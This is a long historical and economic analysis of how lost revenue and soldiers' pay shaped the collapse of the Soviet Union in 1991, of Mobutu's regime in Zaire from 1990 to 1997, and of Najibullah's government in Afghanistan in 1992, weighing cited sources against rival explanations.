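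A loss of $5–8 billion was still serious for a country with so little to spare. Its hard-currency trade surplus had already shrunk from $4.4 billion in 1984 to under $1 billion in 1985, before most of the fall in oil prices, because Soviet oil output was dropping as well. The government sold gold and borrowed a little, and the CIA found that by February 1986 it was cutting planned imports across the board, even of equipment for oil and gas fields. This contradicts Gaidar's claim that the government simply ignored the problem.

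The Soviet Union did not borrow heavily before 1989 either. Neu (1991), in *Soviet International Finance in the Gorbachev Era*, calculates that net borrowing was only $800 million from mid-1985 to the end of 1988. It then rose to about $10 billion in 1989 alone, when the government rushed to import consumer goods in response to shortages and strikes.

Until that autumn the foreign trade bank could borrow at a quarter of a percentage point above the rate at which London banks lent to each other, terms similar to those for Belgium or Canada. In the second quarter of 1990 Western banks reduced their loans by $4.6 billion, mostly by refusing to renew them, and by the summer they would lend only with a guarantee from a Western government. This happened somewhat later than the failed consortium that Gaidar describes, perhaps because the banks refused one very large loan in 1989 but still made smaller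 ones.

The foreign debt was not unusually large, at $55 billion by the end of 1990, or $46 billion after subtracting Soviet deposits abroad. But 42 percent of the bank debt in mid-1990 was due within a year. Like the French crown, the Soviet government had to keep finding lenders to repay its existing loans, and a few months of doubt among lenders were enough to ruin its finances.

Neu also noticed that in 1989 the Soviet Union borrowed $10 billion, although it spent only about $200 million more on hard-currency imports than it earned from exports. He attributes the difference to the several billion dollars a year that Moscow was passing to poorer client states, as cash or as exports that nobody paid for. Cutting this aid was a fourth way to adjust, and much less painful than rationing bread. Moscow eventually did cut it, and its clients in Kabul were among those who lost support.

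The first arrears to foreign suppliers were also partly a choice. They appeared in 1989, while the foreign trade bank still had large deposits abroad. Soviet enterprises had just gained the right to trade for themselves, some had overspent, and the bank refused to rescue them. By early 1991 the state had less choice. Foreign suppliers were waiting for $3–5 billion in overdue payments, and crude exports had fallen by about 45 percent in a year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Soviet Oil Export Volume, Revenues Slide* (1991). The main problem was now that the country had too little oil to sell. The import cuts of 1986 may have made this worse by keeping equipment from the oil fields.

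### Rubles, shortages and the republics' taxes

Soldiers and officials drew their wages in rubles, so the hard-currency crisis cannot explain by itself why Moscow might fail to pay them.

The ruble budget had other problems. In 1985 Gorbachev began a campaign against alcohol, a major source of tax. Liquor sales fell by 80 percent in the first year and the treasury lost 15 billion rubles, which Miller (2016), in *Looking Back a Quarter Century after the USSR's Collapse*, estimates was about as much as it lost from cheaper oil. The state spent even more on subsidies that kept food below its market price. Miller also points to an investment drive known as "acceleration", which caused the first big jump in the money supply but achieved little.

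Soviet officials set most prices, so the extra money did not push them up as it would have in a market economy. People with more rubles emptied the shops instead, and prices rose on the black market. An officer could receive his full pay on time and find hardly anything to buy. His real pay had fallen, though the official price lists would not have shown it. By March 1991 one of Gorbachev's closest aides feared famine in Moscow by June.

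The union government also depended on its fifteen republics to pass on revenue. In December 1990 Russia, by far the largest republic and led by Boris Yeltsin, cut its contribution to the union budget by 85 percent. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Gorbachev told parliament he would soon run out of money to pay soldiers and civil servants. For most of 1991 his government filled the gap with credit from the state bank, which meant printing still more rubles.

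### The coup of August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, declared a state of emergency. They cut Gorbachev off at his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Yeltsin held out in the Russian parliament building, with a large crowd around it. Nobody stormed it, and the coup failed within three days.

Miller argues that the army and the KGB had prevented serious budget cuts for years by threatening a coup, and finally launched one to protect their position. Gorbachev told President George H. W. Bush in 1991 that he had to reduce arms without making the army rise up. Gaidar adds that the coup plotters had no idea where they would get grain or foreign loans if they won.

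This does not explain why the troops failed to act, and there is no sign that the units in Moscow had missed pay. *2nd Russian Revolution*, an American school text, describes key units ignoring frantic orders to attack. The confusion may have started higher up. In an article translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Central Eurasia Military Affairs* (1992), two servicemen described events at Belbek, the airfield near Gorbachev's house. They said about 300 men with 12 armoured vehicles had orders to seize a plane that might be carrying Yeltsin, and to destroy it if anyone resisted. Officers warned the men that they would be severely punished if they refused to fire.

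The men took up their positions. Then the defence minister's plane landed, a second alarm turned out to be false, and in the evening an order came to clear the runway and hide. A plane from Yeltsin's side landed safely with about 40 armed men on board. The brigade commander complained about being told to block the runway and then to clear it. The navy denied helping the plotters, and the two witnesses were in open conflict with their superiors, so their account may be unreliable. If it is roughly right, however, these troops were ready to obey and their commanders lost their nerve.

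Commanders had reason to be nervous, and to wait if they were unsure who would be in power the next week. Soldiers had used force against crowds in several republics over the previous two years, and politicians had then let them take the blame. According to an editorial in the army's newspaper that December, men who rushed to show valour in a political mess could easily end up in prison.

*The Yeltsin Era* (Nagy-Mohacsi and Blejer, 2022) gives two deeper reasons for the army's restraint. Officers had known since the 1970s that the Soviet economy could not match American technology, so they wanted some kind of reform. They also had a strong tradition of leaving domestic politics to civilians. That tradition may have discouraged the lower ranks, but it did not stop the defence minister. The wish for reform seems too general to explain what a colonel did on a particular night.

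### Who paid the army in late 1991

After the coup, Yeltsin moved quickly to take over what remained of the union's finances, a struggle Vladislav Zubok describes in *Collapse* (2021). In November the union had no money to pay its own ministries' staff. Gorbachev asked the Soviet parliament for 30 billion rubles, but the deputies, many of them now sent by Russia, refused. Gorbachev then had to ask Yeltsin, who seized the state bank's branches in Russia on 22 November before granting the credit.

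A week later the state bank was short of money again. Its head, Viktor Gerashchenko, announced that it had 3 billion rubles, enough for a day or two. Unless parliament approved another 90.5 billion, he would stop all union spending from Monday, including spending on the army, according to a report from the time, republished by Interfax as *USSR State Bank only has enough money for a day or two* (2021). Parliament refused and he stopped the transfers. That Saturday night he met Gorbachev and Yeltsin in the Kremlin. Yeltsin guaranteed December's wages for state employees and said that Russia would finance the military, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Russia to Bail Out Soviet Finances* (1991) reported. The next day Russia took control of the Soviet finance ministry.

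The union owed its employees rubles, but in November Russia had taken over the presses that printed them, and Yeltsin ignored a vote by the other republics' leaders to give the presses back. To get new credit from the state bank, the union needed the consent of deputies who answered to a rival government. Gaidar, by then Yeltsin's deputy premier, opposed the credit as a blank cheque for the other republics. Yet he also told Yeltsin that the presses would have to print at least a trillion rubles once prices were free. His side was willing to print money but wanted to decide who received it.

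Yeltsin took care to protect the army. When he stopped Russian payments to most union agencies, he exempted the defence ministry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Takes Control Over Soviet Finances*. He had noticed that Leonid Kravchuk, the leader of Ukraine, was turning the Soviet troops there into a national army and doubling their pay. Yeltsin called this "a powerful political move". In early December he signed a decree raising military pay by 90 percent from 1 January.

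Days later, on 8 December, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union was ceasing to exist. On 11 December Yeltsin explained the decision to the senior commanders, who accepted it. One of his allies denied that the pay rise had influenced them. Still, Gorbachev had also appealed to the commanders, and he had no money to offer them.

Some soldiers did go unpaid that month. In Novosibirsk, officers and conscripts learned on payday that the bank had no money. The military had transferred the funds, but the region had run out of banknotes, and pensioners and other state employees also went unpaid. The local branch of the Russian central bank hoped to pay everyone by the end of the year. These arrears lasted only weeks and came after the state's leaders had agreed to dissolve it.

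Other complaints were older and probably did more to lower morale. In early November the defence minister reported that he could no longer afford to maintain the troops in eastern Germany. Housing was desperately short. In a Kaliningrad battalion that cleared wartime mines, four out of five officers had no home of their own, and the battalion threatened to stop work unless the city provided three flats. This was close to a mutiny, though the dispute was over housing and extra pay for each call-out.

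The army nevertheless held together. The CIA's *The Winter of the Soviet Military* (1991), dated 5 December, forecast that most units would stay intact over the winter, partly because military stores gave soldiers a better living than they would find in civilian life. So soldiers and officials mainly changed paymaster. The Russian army's long pay arrears came after 1991, although prices more than tripled in January 1992 and immediately wiped out the 90 percent pay rise.

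### A bank run by officials

In *Stealing the State*, the political scientist Steven Solnick compares the Soviet collapse to a bank run. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Similarly, Soviet officials who sensed that the central authorities were losing control rushed to seize whatever state property was in their charge. Unlike depositors, they had no right to what they took, because it belonged to their employer, the state.

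Officials had more incentive to steal once others had started. Suppose the authorities can punish ten dishonest managers a month. If twenty managers steal, each has an even chance of being punished, and most will probably decide against it. If two thousand steal, the chance is one in two hundred, and a manager who stays honest gives up his share for nothing. Gorbachev's reforms made such a run on state property more likely, because they gave managers and local leaders more control over it without making clear who owned it.

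Experts from the leading Western economies arrived in November 1991 to discuss the debt and found that much of the oil revenue never reached the finance ministry. State enterprises had almost stopped handing over the foreign currency they earned. Nobody seemed to know what had become of the gold. Gaidar discovered that officials had already allotted 126 million tons of Russian oil, over a quarter of the output, to companies and state enterprises for export.

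By then, disobedience was at least as much a cause of the shortage of money as a result of it. The country still sold oil, but its government could not collect the proceeds. The foreign trade bank was insolvent by the end of October, so its November letter, which Gaidar treats as the end of the Soviet story, partly describes a result of the collapse. This objection is weaker against the earlier steps in his account. Empty shops and the loss of foreign credit in 1990 came first and gave officials good reason to doubt that the centre would last.

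Solnick's comparison fits factory managers and oil exporters better than it fits Yeltsin, who openly claimed Russia's revenue for an elected government. It also fits the army poorly. An officer could sell a truck, and the defence minister worried about illegal arms sales disguised as business, but nobody could take a whole division for himself. If the CIA was right, the army's stores were a reason to stay in the army.

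### Insolvency, lobbies, leadership or defection

Miller thinks the money ran out because powerful groups would not let Gorbachev cut spending. The army, the KGB, the farm bosses and heavy industry all depended on the state budget, and they dominated the party through which he had to govern. Before he became leader, Gorbachev was not allowed to see the details of the defence budget, even as a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In China, by contrast, Deng Xiaoping cut the army's share of industrial investment from 10 percent to under 6 percent and stayed in power.

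This explains the deficits better than oil does, since oil income fell in many countries that kept their budgets under control. But the lobbies' power had limits. By early 1989 Gorbachev had announced plans to remove 500,000 troops and cut defence spending by 14.2 percent over two years, and the CIA's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989) treated these plans as serious. Miller would answer that serious cuts came only in the final year.

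Zubok puts more weight on Gorbachev himself. In a line that Nagy-Mohacsi and Blejer quote, he blames the country's breakup on the weakness of the Kremlin leadership, not the strength of the Russian opposition. He thinks Gorbachev and Yeltsin could probably have kept Ukraine from leaving if they had been able to agree. He also writes that Gorbachev asked Bush for $10–15 billion in October 1991, was offered $1.5 billion, and was too proud to take it. Nagy-Mohacsi and Blejer doubt that better leadership would have saved the union, because any real reform would have given the republics more power and some of them wanted to leave.

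Stephen Kotkin, in *Armageddon Averted* (2001), regards the Soviet Union of 1985 as sluggish but stable. He argues that Gorbachev's attempt to revive socialism undid the system, and that much of the elite then abandoned it and took what they could. His account is close to Solnick's but puts more of the blame on Gorbachev's ideals.

Gaidar's argument is strongest for 1989, when Gorbachev badly needed Western loans and gave up control of Eastern Europe. Even then, it is hard to tell how much the loans mattered, because he disliked using force anyway. The argument is weaker for December 1991. If oil had sold for $29 a barrel, Gorbachev could have bought more grain and kept more of his foreign credit, and the shops would have been less empty. But Yeltsin could still have cut Russia's payments to the union by 85 percent. More than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters chose independence on 1 December,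 and higher oil prices would have done little to change the minds of people who expected independence to make them richer.

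## Zaire, 1990–1997: soldiers paid in worthless money

By September 1991, soldiers in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had gone months without pay, unlike Soviet soldiers, who received their wages almost until the state dissolved. Zairean soldiers looted the capital, Kinshasa, over their pay that year and again in 1993. President Mobutu Sese Seko, a general who had seized power in 1965, nevertheless stayed in power until May 1997 and fell only when several neighbouring states backed a rebel army against him.

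### The loss of copper, cobalt and aid

Mobutu's government lived largely on *rent*, meaning state income that does not come from taxing citizens' work. Its mining company, Gécamines, sold copper and cobalt, and Western governments sent aid to keep an anti-communist ally in central Africa. In September 1990 part of the company's Kamoto mine caved in, and copper output for the year fell by more than 23 percent (Nachega 2005, *Fiscal Dominance and Inflation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*). Gécamines was already in poor shape and had invested too little in new equipment, according to Maton's *Congo 1997-1998*. Willame, Leclercq and colleagues, in *Zaire*, cite an estimate that people around the presidency and other powerful figures drained about $1 billion from the treasury between 1984 and 1989.

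Donors had less need of Mobutu once the Cold War ended, and they objected to his forces' killing of civilians in 1990. By November of that year, they had suspended or ended much of their aid. The export and aid figures below come from a table by the political scientist William Reno, reprinted in Townshend's *Anatomy of State Failure* (2007). The other two columns come from Nachega.

| Year | Copper and cobalt exports ($ million) | Foreign aid ($ million) | Average inflation | Income from printing money (share of GDP) |
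|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1,217 | 634 | 104% | 3.0% |
| 1990 | 1,310 | 823 | 81% | 7.6% |
| 1991 | 743 | 494 | 2,154% | 12.4% |
| 1992 | 427 | 262 | 4,129% | 14.2% |
| 1993 | 190 | 178 | 1,893% | 23.7% |
| 1994 | 240 | 235 | 23,760% | 5.3% |

Between 1990 and 1993 copper and cobalt exports fell by 85 percent and aid by 78 percent. Diamonds became the more valuable export, but they are easy to smuggle, and about half left the country illegally.

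Spending rose just as this income disappeared. In April 1990 Mobutu announced the end of one-party rule, and under public pressure his government spent more on salaries, the civil service and the army. The deficit reached 11 percent of GDP that year and 23 percent in 1992. Nobody would lend to the government and it had used up its foreign reserves, so it borrowed from the central bank, which printed the money.

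A government can buy things with new money only if people are willing to hold it. In 1994 the money supply grew more than twice as fast as in 1993, but printing money raised less than a quarter as much revenue relative to GDP, because people got rid of their zaires as fast as they could. Inflation also shrank the real value of tax receipts, since a tax on March's business might reach the treasury in May, when the money bought much less. Economists call this the Tanzi effect, and *Zaïre's Hyperinflation, 1990-96* (Beaugrand 1997) includes it in a model of Zaire's economy.

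Zaire needed hard currency even to print its own money. By the mid-1990s the central bank needed 650 to 900 million new notes a year. Printing them cost about $50 million, while all the notes in circulation were worth only about $80 million. Each note therefore cost roughly 6 to 8 cents to print, about as much as the smallest one was worth. Watkins reports that Zaire eventually could not find the hard currency to pay the printing company.

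### What inflation did to a soldier's wage

A late wage is worth little when prices rise as fast as they did in Zaire. In November 1991 they rose by 114 percent, according to figures quoted in Planet Banknote's *Zaire Banknotes*. At that rate, a wage paid a month late buys 47 percent of what it would have bought on time. After two months it buys 22 percent, and after three months 10 percent. In November 1993 prices rose by 250 percent, so a month's delay cost a soldier 71 percent of his real pay.

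The treasury could thus settle three months of arrears at face value and pay almost nothing in real terms. Townshend describes officers embezzling their men's salaries, and in a month like November 1991 they hardly needed to falsify the books. An officer could change the payroll into dollars, wait a month and change it back. If the exchange rate had kept up with prices, he could then hand over every zaire he owed and keep more than half the value.

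The zaire lost value so quickly that the worth of a soldier's monthly wage depended on the week he received it. The best guide to what soldiers earned is the largest banknote of early 1993, for five million zaires. It was supposedly worth $2 in January, and by August, according to Christianity Today's *Zaire* (1993), five million zaires were worth at most $1. A soldier who received ten such notes a month, a generous assumption, would have earned $20 in January and at most $10 in August. Willame and colleagues conclude that few soldiers, if any, received a regular wage they could live on.

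### The riots of September 1991

The soldiers who began the first great riot had once been among the best in the army. The 31st Airborne Brigade, stationed at Kinshasa's airport, used to get regular pay, and French advisers made sure its men had proper food, clothing and training. It had fought well in 1978 and 1984. But by September 1991 its men had gone several months without pay, and about 3,000 of them mutinied, marched into the capital and began looting, according to a conflict database at the Strauss Center.

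Civilians joined in, often cheerfully, and over the next few weeks soldiers led looting in almost every city in the country. At least 200 people died. France and Belgium sent nearly 2,000 troops to evacuate foreigners, but a French spokesman told reporters that the troops had not come to save Mobutu, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Riots, Anarchy in Zaire Bring Devastation*.

Mobutu used his presidential guard, the Special Presidential Division (DSP), to stop the looting, then announced an amnesty. In October he accepted the opposition leader Étienne Tshisekedi as prime minister, but dismissed him a week later. The mutineers had wrecked much of the country's modern economy but had not tried to take power. In *Looting, Congo style*, a reporter's recollection, Guy (2021) says Mobutu could no longer pay the whole army, so he kept his guards fed and let the other soldiers loot.

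### The banknote that traders refused

In August 1992 a national conference made Tshisekedi prime minister again. That December the central bank began printing a five-million-zaire note to pay soldiers and officials who had gone months without proper pay, according to *Zaire's 'Caligula' clings to power*, an article in the left-wing newspaper Green Left. Tshisekedi said the note would add to inflation and told shopkeepers to refuse it. Mobutu threatened to close their businesses and charge them with treason, but most still refused the note.

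On 28 January 1993 soldiers in Kinshasa rioted after discovering that they could not spend their wages. They had no arrears from that payday, but their real pay was close to zero. This time they attacked ordinary people as well as businesses. Soon afterwards, TIME's *Tender into Tinder* reported up to 50 civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch (1994) later gave estimates of 300 to more than 1,000 dead, including many regular soldiers killed by the DSP. Some of Mobutu's elite troops also used the chaos to attack newspapers, churches and opposition politicians.

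Many soldiers directed their anger at the opposition. In late February they held some 400 members of the transitional parliament hostage for three days. They demanded that the members make the note legal tender and force merchants to accept it, and rejected the new interim constitution. This suited Mobutu so well that he may have encouraged it, but the soldiers also had their own reason to resent the prime minister, who had told shops not to take their money.

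Mobutu could not make market traders sell food for the notes he ordered the central bank to issue. Later that year, the government introduced a new currency and tried to withdraw the old one-million-zaire notes, but people in the diamond region of Kasai went on using them. By 1995 the old notes were gaining value against the new currency.

### How Mobutu stayed in power

Mobutu could not pay all his soldiers, so he put his guards, the DSP, first. Willame and colleagues judged that Zaire could afford 10,000 to 12,000 soldiers. It had about 60,000 in the regular army and gendarmerie, by a United Nations estimate, and another 6,000 to 10,000 in the DSP. Proper wages for the DSP would have used up most of what the country could afford. Mobutu could favor the DSP because he controlled the money. By Reno's figures, the president controlled 28 percent of the state budget in 1972 and 95 percent in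 1992.

The DSP had higher and more regular pay, better food and better housing than other units, according to *Zaire Army*, a GlobalSecurity.org profile. Many of its men came from Mobutu's own ethnic group, the Ngbandi, or from neighbouring peoples, so pay was not their only reason for loyalty. Reports from late 1993 suggest that even the DSP went weeks without wages, and that only Mobutu's personal guards, known as the Owls, were still paid regularly. The DSP stayed loyal anyway. Its men could also earn money guarding businesses in Kinshasa, and they probably expected to fare badly under anyone else.

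The rest of the army lived increasingly by robbery. The US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1986* already described underpaid soldiers and police extorting money from civilians, years before the hyperinflation. In the 1990s, extortion, theft and ransom became the soldiers' main source of income. As Mobutu ran out of money for his generals, he let them profit from smuggling and from gold, diamond and cobalt mines. Letting the army support itself this way cost the treasury nothing at first, but it drove business beyond the reach of tax collectors and left the government with even less to pay in wages.

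In parts of the country, businessmen protected themselves from looting by paying the local garrison. Bukavu, in the east, was one of the few cities to escape both waves of looting, and its residents had paid the soldiers. But such a bargain could break down when a new unit arrived or the soldiers made new demands, and soldiers paid by local merchants had little reason to risk their lives for Mobutu.

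Mobutu's civilian opponents could not organize a rival government strong enough to replace him. More than 300 parties registered after he allowed them, and he paid some of them. His opponents agreed on removing him but competed to take his place. From March 1993 Zaire had two prime ministers, one recognized by Mobutu and the other by the transitional parliament.

The opposition briefly had a chance to win over the army. In early 1992 the government clumsily tried to implicate soldiers in a supposed coup, and as a result many soldiers came to see human rights lawyers as heroes. Tshisekedi's defence minister, who came from an ethnic group close to Mobutu's, also reassured soldiers about their future. But in early 1993 Mobutu replaced moderate commanders with hard-liners, and the quarrel over the banknote can only have made soldiers trust Tshisekedi less.

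### An army that could not fight

These methods protected Mobutu from his own soldiers but left the country poorly defended. In the main armoured brigade, 70 to 80 percent of the tanks were often out of order. A Chinese team got most of them running in 1985, but they soon broke down again. Soldiers stole spare parts to sell, and maintenance crews spent much of the day looking for other income. American advisers found that sometimes only a free lunch would get the crews to work even half a day.

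Low pay was only part of the problem. Mobutu feared a coup, so from the 1970s onwards he removed many trained officers and had his commanders report to him separately so that they could not easily act together. Such precautions protect a ruler from his officers but weaken the army he needs against other opponents. Powell (2014), in *Trading Coups for Civil War*, finds that they generally make civil war more likely.

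The army had been weak even when the treasury had more money. In 1977 and 1978 it needed foreign help to drive out about 2,000 exiles who had invaded the southern province of Katanga. But the 31st Airborne Brigade, under the same president, fought effectively as long as its men were paid and fed, and looted the capital when they were not. This is good evidence that pay mattered, although French advisers also improved the brigade's training and leadership.

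### The invasion of 1996–1997

After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, more than a million Hutu refugees crossed into eastern Zaire. Tens of thousands of the killers came with them and raided Rwanda from the camps. Zairian soldiers in the region no longer received pay, and even the DSP troops there had begun robbing people. Some soldiers sold weapons to both sides in the local ethnic fighting.

In late 1996 Zairian authorities ordered ethnic Tutsis to leave the east, and a Tutsi militia rebelled. Rwanda and Uganda, later joined by other neighbours, gave it weapons and helped it form an alliance under Laurent Kabila, an old opponent of Mobutu. Several thousand foreign soldiers, most of them Rwandan, fought alongside the rebels. *Zaire after Mobutu* (Emizet, 1997) reports that by January 1997 the Zairian government was saying that Rwandan, Ugandan and Burundian troops were attacking on three fronts.

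Mobutu now looked for money to fight the war. A defence official told the Mail & Guardian that his ministry had received several tens of millions of dollars from elsewhere in the budget. But the money could not quickly repair tanks or win back men who had lived by robbery for years. Most Zairian soldiers fled or changed sides, and no Western army came to help, as some had in the 1970s. Kabila's forces took Kinshasa on 17 May 1997, about seven months after the war began. Thousands of unpaid soldiers there readily handed in their weapons, the Minnesota Daily reported, and one former captain said he expected a living wage under Kabila. They had already lost the war by then, so their surrender is weaker evidence of the role of pay than the earlier flight of the garrisons.

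It is hard to blame Mobutu's fall on unpaid wages alone, because he survived the worst inflation, in 1994, and was still in power when it had dropped to about 600 percent a year by 1996. Zimbabwe's government later survived an even worse hyperinflation. Willame and colleagues, whose analysis mostly predates the invasion, thought large-scale political violence unlikely because no faction could gather enough power. They were wrong, mainly because the power came from abroad.

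Even a well-paid Zairian army might have lost to Rwandan troops, given how badly the army had done against 2,000 exiles. But it would probably have made the Rwandans fight for much more of the country, and a slower war would have given Mobutu time to find allies or negotiate. He fell in 1997 because of the invasion, and years without proper pay help to explain why a fairly small force could cross Zaire so quickly.

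Almost six years passed between the paratroopers' mutiny and the fall of Kinshasa. In 1991 the mutineers had shown that Mobutu could not control most of his army, but they had no leader to replace him and could gain more by looting than by attacking his guards. Kabila later offered soldiers a new government to join, and his foreign allies supplied troops who could defeat the few units still willing to fight.

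## Afghanistan in 1992 and Syria in 2024: armies dependent on foreign backers

Mobutu lost most of his Western aid by 1991 and held on until 1997. President Mohammad Najibullah of Afghanistan lost his Soviet aid at the end of 1991, and by mid-April 1992 he was hiding in the United Nations office in Kabul. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad fell on 8 December 2024, eleven days after rebels began an offensive that few expected to succeed.

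Both rulers' armies depended on foreign governments. Moscow gave Najibullah the money, food and weapons he used to hire Afghans to fight. Assad paid his own soldiers, though poorly, but left much of the hardest fighting to Russian pilots, militias backed by Iran, and the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah.

### What Moscow sent to Kabul

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 to keep a communist government in power. They fought the mujahideen, Islamic guerrillas armed by the United States, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, and completed their withdrawal in February 1989. According to *Post-Cold War State Disintegration* (Rubin, 1993), American and Pakistani intelligence expected President Najibullah, a former secret police chief, to fall soon afterwards. He lasted another three years, largely because Moscow kept supplying him.

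Weitz's *Moscow's Endgame in Afghanistan* reports that observers in 1990 put Soviet economic and military aid at $2–6 billion a year. They thought the United States gave the guerrillas about $300 million, and Saudi Arabia roughly the same. A Soviet defence ministry letter in the Bukovsky Archive, *21 March 1990 (No 318/2/0354) Military assistance* (2017), lists the military aid at 2.5 billion roubles in 1989 and a planned 1.4 billion in 1990. The 1989 figure was about $4 billion at the official exchange rate, which overvalued the rouble.

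The letter also lists 54 aeroplanes that the ministry would supply to Kabul from its own stocks in 1990. Townshend gives the same number for that year's deliveries, along with at least 380 tanks and 865 armoured personnel carriers. Smaller items included telephones, batteries, rivets and sealant. Six Soviet specialists had just gone to Afghanistan to help repair damaged aircraft. Najibullah had asked for 17 more planes, but the ministry wanted to wait for funding because Moscow was already cutting its own defence budget.

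Soviet food and fuel may have mattered as much as weapons. Most of the food came by air, which made it expensive. The journalist Ahmed Rashid, whom Weitz quotes, thought in late 1989 that Soviet supplies were keeping the Afghan economy going and giving Najibullah the means to win over his opponents.

Najibullah's government raised little money at home. In a talk, Rubin said that Afghan governments never seemed to spend more than about 10 percent of GDP, and that they paid for the army and police first with foreign aid and then with sales of natural gas to the Soviet Union. The gas exports ended in 1989 because the technicians who ran the fields left with the Soviet troops, and Najibullah then had to rely on aid and printing money.

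Najibullah had a regular army of 55,000 men and a presidential guard of 10,000, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *Lessons of the Soviet Withdrawal from Afghanistan*. He also paid guerrilla commanders to change sides or stop fighting. Many groups accepted arms, supplies and money and became militias that guarded towns, roads and installations, according to the Library of Congress's *The Demise of the Soviet Union, 1991*. Their commanders also received fiefdoms (Afghan Eye, 2022).

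The strongest militia belonged to Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Uzbek. His unit had 20,000 regular and militia soldiers, according to *Junbish-i Milli-yi Islami*, a profile by the Swedish conflict database UCDP. That was more than a third the size of the regular army. Militias like his had begun by guarding the northern gas fields, and by 1990 the government could hardly have held the north without them.

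### From the cut-off to the fall of Kabul

After the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, Najibullah's main supporters in the Soviet army and government lost their influence. On 13 September the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop sending weapons to either side in Afghanistan from 1 January 1992. The agreement did not cover food or fuel, and in mid-December the Russian vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, was still promising Kabul economic and technical aid. But Russia had little to give, and Afghanistan Analysts Network's *Two Interventions* (2012) dates the end of both military and economic support to the end of 1991.

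The guerrillas also stopped receiving American weapons, but they had been getting far less than Kabul. Several groups earned money from smuggling and some from opium, and private donors in the Gulf kept sending funds. The agreement to cut off both sides therefore hurt Kabul much more than its enemies. In January, The Christian Science Monitor's *Looming Afghan Terror?* predicted a financial crisis that could hasten the government's fall.

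In January 1992, the government suspected the northern militias of claiming wages for recruits who did not exist, and said it would pay them fewer salaries. It then ordered General Abdul Mumin, who had been passing extra supplies to the militias, to give up his command at Hairatan. This border post at the northern end of Kabul's supply road held large stocks of weapons. Mumin and other northern generals feared that Najibullah would replace them with fellow Pashtuns, the country's largest ethnic group, and they rebelled. Dostum led the rebellion and allied with Ahmad Shah Massoud, the most powerful guerrilla commander in the north-east.

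In February 1992, UN mediators were trying to arrange a meeting of Afghans from all sides to choose an interim government. Najibullah put off naming his delegates because naming them would have shown that he was ready to leave.

Under pressure from mediators, Najibullah announced on 18 March 1992 that he would hand over power once the parties had agreed on an interim government. The next day Dostum and his allies took Mazar-i-Sharif, the main northern city. They now controlled all the military forces between the former Soviet border and the outskirts of Kabul.

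By mid-April 1992 the air force command at Bagram, 70 kilometres north of Kabul, had surrendered to Massoud. A UN plane was supposed to bring in the interim government on the night of 15 April and take Najibullah out, but the northern coalition flew 750 to 1,000 troops into Kabul airport and stopped Najibullah from leaving. Across the country, governors and garrison commanders handed over to local guerrilla leaders, mostly on friendly terms. In Kabul, Pashtun officers let in and armed fighters loyal to Massoud's rival, Gulbuddin Hekmatyar. On 26 April Massoud and Dostum sent their forces into the rest of the city to drive Hekmatyar's men out, and three days later a mujahideen government arrived.

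### Missing pay or missing fuel?

The northern revolt began within about three weeks of the cut-off, which can hardly have left the militias with long arrears by then. Their commanders seem to have acted on what they expected to lose. The planned pay cut also threatened commanders more than their men. If a commander drew 20,000 salaries but had only 15,000 soldiers, and the treasury struck off the other 5,000 names, he would lose a quarter of what Kabul sent him, but every real soldier would still get his wage.

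In the regular army, by contrast, inflation cut the soldiers' real pay because Kabul covered its deficit by printing afghanis, much as in Zaire. This must have hurt morale. But generals and militia leaders changed sides first, and there is little sign that ordinary soldiers started the collapse in the way that paratroopers in Kinshasa started the looting of 1991.

A lack of fuel and spare parts explains even less. Kabul was short of fuel and food at the end of the winter, but its military units had enough supplies to fight indefinitely, according to the Library of Congress's *The Fall of Kabul, April 1992*. Experts cited by Weitz had expected both sides' stockpiles to last at least several years. The northern coalition also had enough working aircraft and fuel to fly its soldiers to Kabul. The air force would eventually have struggled without Soviet engines and repair crews, but the government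 fell too soon for that to matter much.

The revolt partly caused the shortages in the capital. The Christian Science Monitor's *Consequences in Kabul* reports that Dostum and his allies cut the government's transport links with Central Asia, which made the food shortage worse. Dostum also gained the stores at Hairatan and could reward his followers with supplies that Moscow had sent to Najibullah.

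### Ethnic politics and Najibullah's mistakes

The strongest rival explanation is that northerners no longer wanted Pashtuns to command them. Giustozzi (2005), in *The ethnicisation of an Afghan faction*, calls the northern movement a reaction against Kabul's attempt to regain control from leaders who had won considerable autonomy during the war. In July 1990, when Soviet deliveries were very large, Dostum reportedly said in Moscow that Uzbeks and Turkmens would no longer accept Pashtun command everywhere. In January 1992 he rejected a Pashtun general whom Najibullah had sent to restore order.

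The rebels came from several ethnic groups. Uzbeks held 14 places on the movement's first executive council, and the other members included eight Tajiks and six Hazaras but no Pashtuns, although many Pashtuns lived in the north. Most of the five or six million refugees abroad were Pashtuns, and the war had given northern groups their own armies. Rubin sees this shift in power behind the revolt and thinks the Soviet-funded state had hidden it.

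The end of Soviet support explains the timing of Dostum's break with Najibullah in January 1992 better than ethnic resentment does, though resentment explains whom he allied with. Dostum had complained about Pashtun command in 1990 but went on fighting for Najibullah for another year and a half. Soviet money had given ambitious northern commanders a reason to put up with the government in Kabul, and it ran out just as the government tried to discipline them.

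Some members of the regime turned against Najibullah even while the money lasted. In March 1990 the defence minister, Shahnawaz Tanai, joined Hekmatyar in a coup attempt that nearly succeeded. Tanai belonged to the ruling party's largely Pashtun faction and Najibullah to its rival, which was itself divided. Halliday (1999), in *Soviet foreign policymaking and the Afghanistan war*, thinks the infighting grew worse after July 1991, when Najibullah's predecessor, Babrak Karmal, returned from Moscow. Najibullah believed that the KGB and the CIA had agreed to send Karmal back to destroy his government. That sounds far-fetched, and a senior KGB officer denied it, but Karmal's brother did command the northern troops who held Kabul airport in April 1992.

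Najibullah also made at least two serious mistakes. Just after losing his foreign income, he provoked the man who controlled his main supply depot. Then, on 18 March, he announced that he would resign, although no one was ready to replace him. From then on, officers who obeyed him were risking their lives for a president who had promised to leave. The UN and its members had pressed him to make that promise, so they share the blame.

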